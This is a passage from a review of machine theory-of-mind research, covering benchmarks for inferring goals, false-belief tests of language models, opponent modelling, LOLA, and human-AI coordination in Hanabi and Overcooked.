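If a network has learned a shortcut, it should fail when the situation changes and the shortcut stops working. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tests this with short 3D animations based on infant experiments. The four scenarios cover an agent's preferences, its efficiency, obstacles hidden from view, and the trade-off between effort and reward. Each trial first shows a model how an agent usually behaves, and the model then rates how surprising a new video is. Accuracy is the proportion of pairs in which the model rates the surprising video higher than the expected one, so guessing gives 0.50. A single human observer scores 0.91.

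The researchers compared an inverse-planning model with an extended ToMnet that could handle varying sets of objects. They gave both models the true positions of everything in the scene.

| Accuracy | Extended ToMnet | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| All trial types seen in training | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One type of trial left out of training | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| One whole scenario left out | 0.71 | 0.94 |

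The extended ToMnet's results here are direct evidence of a shortcut. In two of the four types of preference trial, the agent always moves away from the object behind the harder obstacle. The model scored 1.00 on both, but 0.57 and 0.67 on the other two, where that cue didn't help. Shu and colleagues concluded that it was using the obstacle and ignoring what the agent had preferred earlier. Its lowest score, 0.05, was on trials in which an agent walks through a solid wall, after training that excluded that type of trial. It nearly always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than taking the proper route.

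The inverse-planning model contained a physics engine as well as a planner, so it could account for walls without training. The extended ToMnet had to learn physics and psychology together from 1,920 training trials, and Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on this dataset alone will not work. The comparison therefore shows how much built-in knowledge helps when data are scarce, but not that a network trained on far more varied data would fail in the same way.

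The gap is even wider on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, whose tests Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) designed to differ systematically from the training episodes. In the preference task, an agent goes eight times to the same object, always in roughly the same place. The two objects then trade places, and the model should expect the agent to follow the object. Three neural networks got this right in 26.3%, 48.3% and 47.6% of test pairs, where chance is 50%. The two near chance tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was nearer. The one that scored 26.3% had learned that the agent preferred a place. All three models borrowed ToMnet's idea of summarising an agent's past behaviour in an embedding, but used different networks to predict the next video frame or the next action.

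A Bayesian model scored 99.7% on the same task. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) extended inverse planning by inferring each agent's preferences and its β over several episodes. In the model, an agent picks a goal in each episode according to its preferences and pursues it by softmax choice. The model is hierarchical because it infers the agent's lasting traits as well as its goal in each episode. It can therefore infer that a particular agent wanders, and stop predicting efficient behaviour. On trials that test this, it scored 96.6%, while the networks scored between 50.1% and 73.8%.

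But the Bayesian model received the positions of objects directly, while the networks had to work from images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also wrote out by hand how agents move, the penalty for each step and how keys open locks, and they tuned the model's final plausibility rating on artificial examples. They acknowledge that this work gets harder as environments become more realistic. The benchmark tests whether a model predicts that agents will have stable preferences and act efficiently, and inverse planning assumes both. Neither benchmark includes false beliefs, so their results don't show what ToMnet had learned from the swaps.

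### The same dispute over language models

Language models learn from far more behaviour than ToMnet did, though mostly through written descriptions. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none, the first GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. Nobody had designed the models to do this. Kosinski suggests that because texts are full of people who believe different things, keeping track of who believes what helps a model predict the next word.

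In one story, a bag full of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate". Sam reads the label but cannot see inside, and the model has to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label, and gave the new version to GPT-3.5.

| Story | Probability of "chocolate" |
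|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

These changes separate what someone believes from the cues that usually go with it, which the gridworld test could not do. GPT-3.5 seems to have followed the label, but not consistently. With the transparent bag, it was more likely to say that Sam was delighted because she loves popcorn. Ullman argues that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers rather than learned to multiply.

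*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a later version of Kosinski's paper, added controls in which the person looks inside, the label is correct, or somebody tells them the truth. A model now had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. In a story very similar to one that GPT-3.5 had failed, a cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, and GPT-4 gave the right answer 99.6% of the time. Ullman's results therefore don't hold for language models in general, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old.

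A model may also fail an altered story for reasons other than not understanding beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, say that people also do worse on the altered stories, although the models did much worse still.

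Hu and colleagues think the two sides are partly answering different questions. Most of the evidence in favour shows that models match human behaviour, while most of the evidence against is meant to show that they do not use the same computation as people, and both can be true. For example, a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself. Hu and colleagues also warn that a company may train a model on the examples it failed, so that it passes next time because it has already seen them. This is less likely for Kosinski's models, which learned from data collected before September 2021, but outsiders cannot check what happens to a closed model after its release.

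They would rather test for the computation, and they suggest inverse planning as one candidate. But psychologists have not settled which computation people use. People may invert a theory of how others plan, imagine what they would do themselves, or judge directly from visible cues. Until this is clearer, finding that a language model does not do inverse planning would not show that it understands people differently from how we do.

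The disagreement about behaviour continues in recent work. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that small language models trained by reinforcement learning do not acquire a theory of mind that generalizes. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did produce theory-of-mind skills that carried over to new tests. That study also included a search for shortcuts in the test sets. An advanced language model, used for part of the search, found about 80% of the simple ones.

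Researchers have also begun to look inside language models, as Aru and colleagues had urged. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a model uses a single internal slot for both what a character believes and what is true, and separates the two by how it routes information over that slot. Beliefs about other people's beliefs use the same slot. The paper also cites a study of 41 open-weight models by Trott and colleagues, which found that larger models are more sensitive to what a character knows. A rule about labels or distances would not require an internal distinction between belief and reality, but a model could have that distinction without working out anyone's plans.

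## Modelling other agents while acting with them

Inverse planning and ToMnet predict the behaviour of agents they only observe. An agent that acts among others has a harder problem, because its best action depends on what they do, and they may be learning too. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player tends to show heads, the first learns to show heads as well, so the second learns to show tails, and the first has to adapt again. The only stable solution is for both to choose at random with equal chances. A learner that treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings will find those surroundings changing as the other player learns. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of such learners on this game. The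 pairs never reached the stable solution when they calculated their updates exactly, and reached it only 13% of the time when they estimated them from play.

Agent modelling means building a predictive model of another agent's actions, goals or beliefs. Researchers call it opponent modelling when the other agent is a rival. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, review seven main methods, including these three:

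- Policy reconstruction estimates what the other agent does in each situation. If she has shown heads in 12 of 20 rounds, the model gives heads a probability of 0.6. Simple counting works badly if she changes her behaviour.
- Type-based reasoning starts with a list of possible strategies, such as "always heads" or "switch after a loss", and uses Bayes' rule to work out which one the other agent is following. As in inverse planning, somebody has to supply the list.
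- Recursive reasoning asks what the other agent expects, including what she expects the modeller to do.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) formalised recursive reasoning with the interactive POMDP in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. An agent in this framework assigns a probability to every combination of a world state and a model of the other agent, rather than to world states alone. That model can include the other agent's own beliefs.

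In one example, Sally and Anne play a game with the same two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Sally gains 10 points if she finds the prize and loses 100 if she finds the tiger. She can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger's growl, but it seems to come from the correct side only 85% of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the game randomly places the tiger and the prize behind the doors again for the next turn.

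After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points to Sally, so she should listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.97, provided that Anne did not open a door in between. What Sally makes of this depends on her level:

| Level | What Sally has beliefs about |
|---|---|
| 0 | Where the tiger is. Anne is just noise. |
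| 1 | Where the tiger is, and where Anne thinks it is. |
| 2 | Where the tiger is, where Anne thinks it is, and what Anne thinks Sally believes. |

At level 0, Sally might assume that Anne opens a door on 20% of turns. The second growl from the left raises her belief that the tiger is there only to 0.95. At level 1, if she knows that Anne also started with no information, she can work out that one growl isn't enough to make Anne open a door either. The tiger must therefore have stayed put, and Sally's belief rises to 0.97. She can also calculate that after the first growl there was a 0.745 chance that Anne had heard it from the left too (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). At level 2, she would also consider whether Anne expects her to open a door soon, since that would make Anne stop trusting earlier growls.

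Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi solved the game only up to level 1. The level-1 agent did better than the level-0 agent whenever the game lasted more than one turn. But the computation required grows quickly with depth. If an agent considers M models at each level, reasoning to level l means solving about M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models at each level, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduced the computation needed to track nested beliefs by following a sample of them, but this did not reduce the number of possible plans.

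An observer can also run this kind of reasoning backwards, inferring agents' goals from their movements. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, extended inverse planning to two agents, each of which wants to approach or avoid the other. Each agent's reward depends on the length of the shortest path between them, and the observer uses both agents' movements to infer both goals. Twenty people watched pairs of dots in small mazes and judged what each dot was doing. When a red dot moved towards a green one and ignored an exit behind it, people thought it was approaching, because a fleeing dot would have used the exit. When the exit was closed, they were unsure. The inverse-planning model made the same distinction, while a rule based only on the direction of movement gave the same answer in both cases.

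The experiment does not show how deeply people reason, because a model in which each dot expects the other to move randomly fitted the data about as well as one in which each dot anticipates the other's plans.

### Using oneself as the model

Self-Other Modeling (SOM) needs neither a hand-written planner nor a separate model of the other agent. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for games in which each player has a hidden goal. It works as follows:

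1. To act, the agent's network takes in the state of the game, its own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal.
2. After the other player moves, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped.
3. It adjusts its guess to make the observed move more probable, usually ten times per step, and uses the new guess when it next acts.

This is close to inverse planning, with the agent's own learned policy in place of a rational planner. In step 2, the agent uses its own true goal as the other player's guess about that goal, so it cannot represent a player who guesses wrong.

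In the first game, two players collect coins of three colours, and each has one colour as its goal. Their shared reward is the sum of the squares of the numbers of coins they collect in the two goal colours, minus the square of the number in the third. Four coins of each goal colour and none of the third earn them 32, but four, two and two earn only 16. SOM agents picked up clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents using two rival methods learned to predict their partner's next move and were right about half the time. This was not enough to make them cooperate well, because they still took as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's.

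In the second game, the players compete for scarce ingredients. SOM won about 75–80% of games against the methods without an explicit goal estimate and lost 15–20%. Its advantage was smaller in the third game, where one player must hold a door open for the other. Across the games, SOM correctly inferred the other player's goal in about 60–80% of episodes.

These results are good evidence that inferring a goal can help, but the setting suits the method. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that SOM assumes other agents work exactly as it does. Raileanu and colleagues left games with unfamiliar agents to future work.

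### Changing what the other agent learns

SOM estimates what another agent wants now. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), instead allows for how an agent's behaviour will change what the other learns. They tested it on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player scores:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1 | −3 |
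| Player defects | 0 | −2 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two players who each take the other's behaviour as fixed learn to defect and get −2 each. In a repeated game, this can be avoided by tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A learner playing against it has a reason to cooperate, because a player who keeps defecting soon gets −2 per round, while one who cooperates gets −1.

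Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total scores. The symbol ∇₁ gives the direction in which changing θ₁ raises a quantity fastest, and ∇₂ does the same for θ₂. An ordinary learner improves its policy by a small step of size δ:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take an ordinary step of its own, η ∇₂V₂, and adds a term for the effect of θ₁ on that step:

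θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the first agent's policy would alter the second agent's learning step. The factor (∇₂V₁)ᵀ measures how much a change in the second agent's policy would affect the first agent's score. Becoming more like tit-for-tat raises the first agent's score through this term, because it steers the second agent towards cooperation.

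With exact updates, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of ordinary learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. A deeper version, which models the other agent as a LOLA learner, gained nothing against a LOLA agent, and both scored worse than two LOLA agents playing each other.

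The exact version of LOLA needs to know the other agent's full policy, which a rival would rarely reveal. In a larger game where taking the other player's coins hurts them, LOLA agents that could see each other's policies picked coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the policies from behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) tries to remove this inconsistency. LOLA does not represent what the other agent believes, so it models other agents without much theory of mind.

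### Can self-play do without models?

Self-play means training agents only against or alongside copies of themselves. It has produced excellent players of Go and other games without any explicit model of the opponent. It works because, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can prepare for the best possible opponent, and any mistake by a weaker one only helps. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show why this reasoning fails in cooperation. In their examples, a human mistake raises the machine's score from the expected 3 points to 7 in a competitive game, but lowers it from the expected 8 to 1 in a cooperative one.

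The card game Hanabi tests this argument. Players work together to build five coloured stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a player's cards of one colour or number. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. For example, they may infer that a partner pointed out a green card because it is ready to play.

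Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found in *The Hanabi Challenge* that agents trained through self-play can do well with the partners they trained with. Their strongest general-purpose learner averaged 22.73 points in two-player games after 20 billion training steps. The best two-player result, 23.92, came from an agent that explicitly tracks what players can infer from one another's actions, so explicit modelling may have helped even when partners had trained together.

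Scores fell sharply when Bard and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs. Each agent had scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but some got almost nothing with any new partner. One agent had learned to use colour hints to mean that the partner could discard a certain card, while another used them to show which card to play. The researchers contrast this with human beginners, who signal playable cards in their first game, apparently by considering what their partners know and intend.

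### Reading less into a partner's moves

Off-belief learning tries to stop arbitrary codes from forming. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start with a fixed policy π₀, usually random play, and train a new policy π₁. The new agent interprets everything its partner has done so far as if π₀ had chosen it, but expects everyone to follow π₁ from now on. In symbols, the value of a situation is

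V(h) = Σ B₀(s | h) × V₁(s)

where h is what the agent has seen and done, B₀ is the probability of each possible state s if everyone has followed π₀ so far, and V₁ is the expected score if everyone now follows π₁. If past moves were random, a hint that a card is green shows only that it is green.

"Off-Belief Learning" illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Agents trained together by self-play agree on a code for the light, but half of the pairs choose the opposite code, so agents from different pairs score either 10 or −10. An agent that expects a random partner ends the game, because it thinks Bob would guess at random even if he could see the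 pet. With off-belief learning, Bob infers nothing from the light, but Alice expects him to act sensibly on what he sees. She gives up 5 points to show him the pet, and they reliably earn 5 points overall.

Using the level-1 policy, π₁, as the new starting policy gives level 2, and so on. At higher levels, agents do draw conclusions from a partner's choices, but they all build on the same sensible interpretation. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. SAD, a self-play method, used a different network, so its scores are not strictly comparable. Other-Play prevents agents from giving arbitrary meanings to interchangeable things, such as colours. In k-level reasoning, each level learns the best response to the level below.

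| Method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| k-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 ignores what a partner's choices might reveal, yet it cooperated with the imitation player better than any earlier method. Much of the difficulty in cooperating with strangers therefore comes from reading too much into their behaviour. The further gains up to level 4 suggest that some reasoning about partners helps, as long as everyone's reasoning has the same starting point. But recursion alone is not enough. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that versions of k-level reasoning did not produce high scores between separately trained Hanabi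 agents. The imitation player is also only a stand-in for people, who can adapt to a partner during a game.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with real people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained a new agent to cooperate with this imitation. They compared this agent with others trained through self-play or together in a population.

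The agents that had trained only with other agents did very well when paired with each other but much worse with a second imitation of human play that none of them had trained with. In a study with 60 people, the agent that had trained with imitated humans scored higher than both of the other agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In one ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents would only go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

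This is strong evidence that an agent needs experience of how its partners behave, but weaker evidence that it needs theory of mind, because the imitation network only maps situations to actions and represents no goals or beliefs. A poor model can also do harm. A planning agent given a slightly wrong model of its partner got stuck in loops.

Training with a varied set of partners may sometimes be enough. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, which had trained with many different conventions, beat the average score of people playing with an expert human, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.045). An agent trained this way can still fail to do what a particular person wants. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with a varied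 population ignored a person's attempts to make tomato soup and added onions, making soups that were worth nothing.

To avoid that mistake, an agent has to adjust to its partner during the game. *CooT* (2025) aims to learn this adjustment from recent play. Such an agent might learn to stop adding onions after seeing its partner pick up tomatoes, whether or not it represented the partner as wanting tomato soup. In the paper's human study, people played with seven agents in each of three kitchens.
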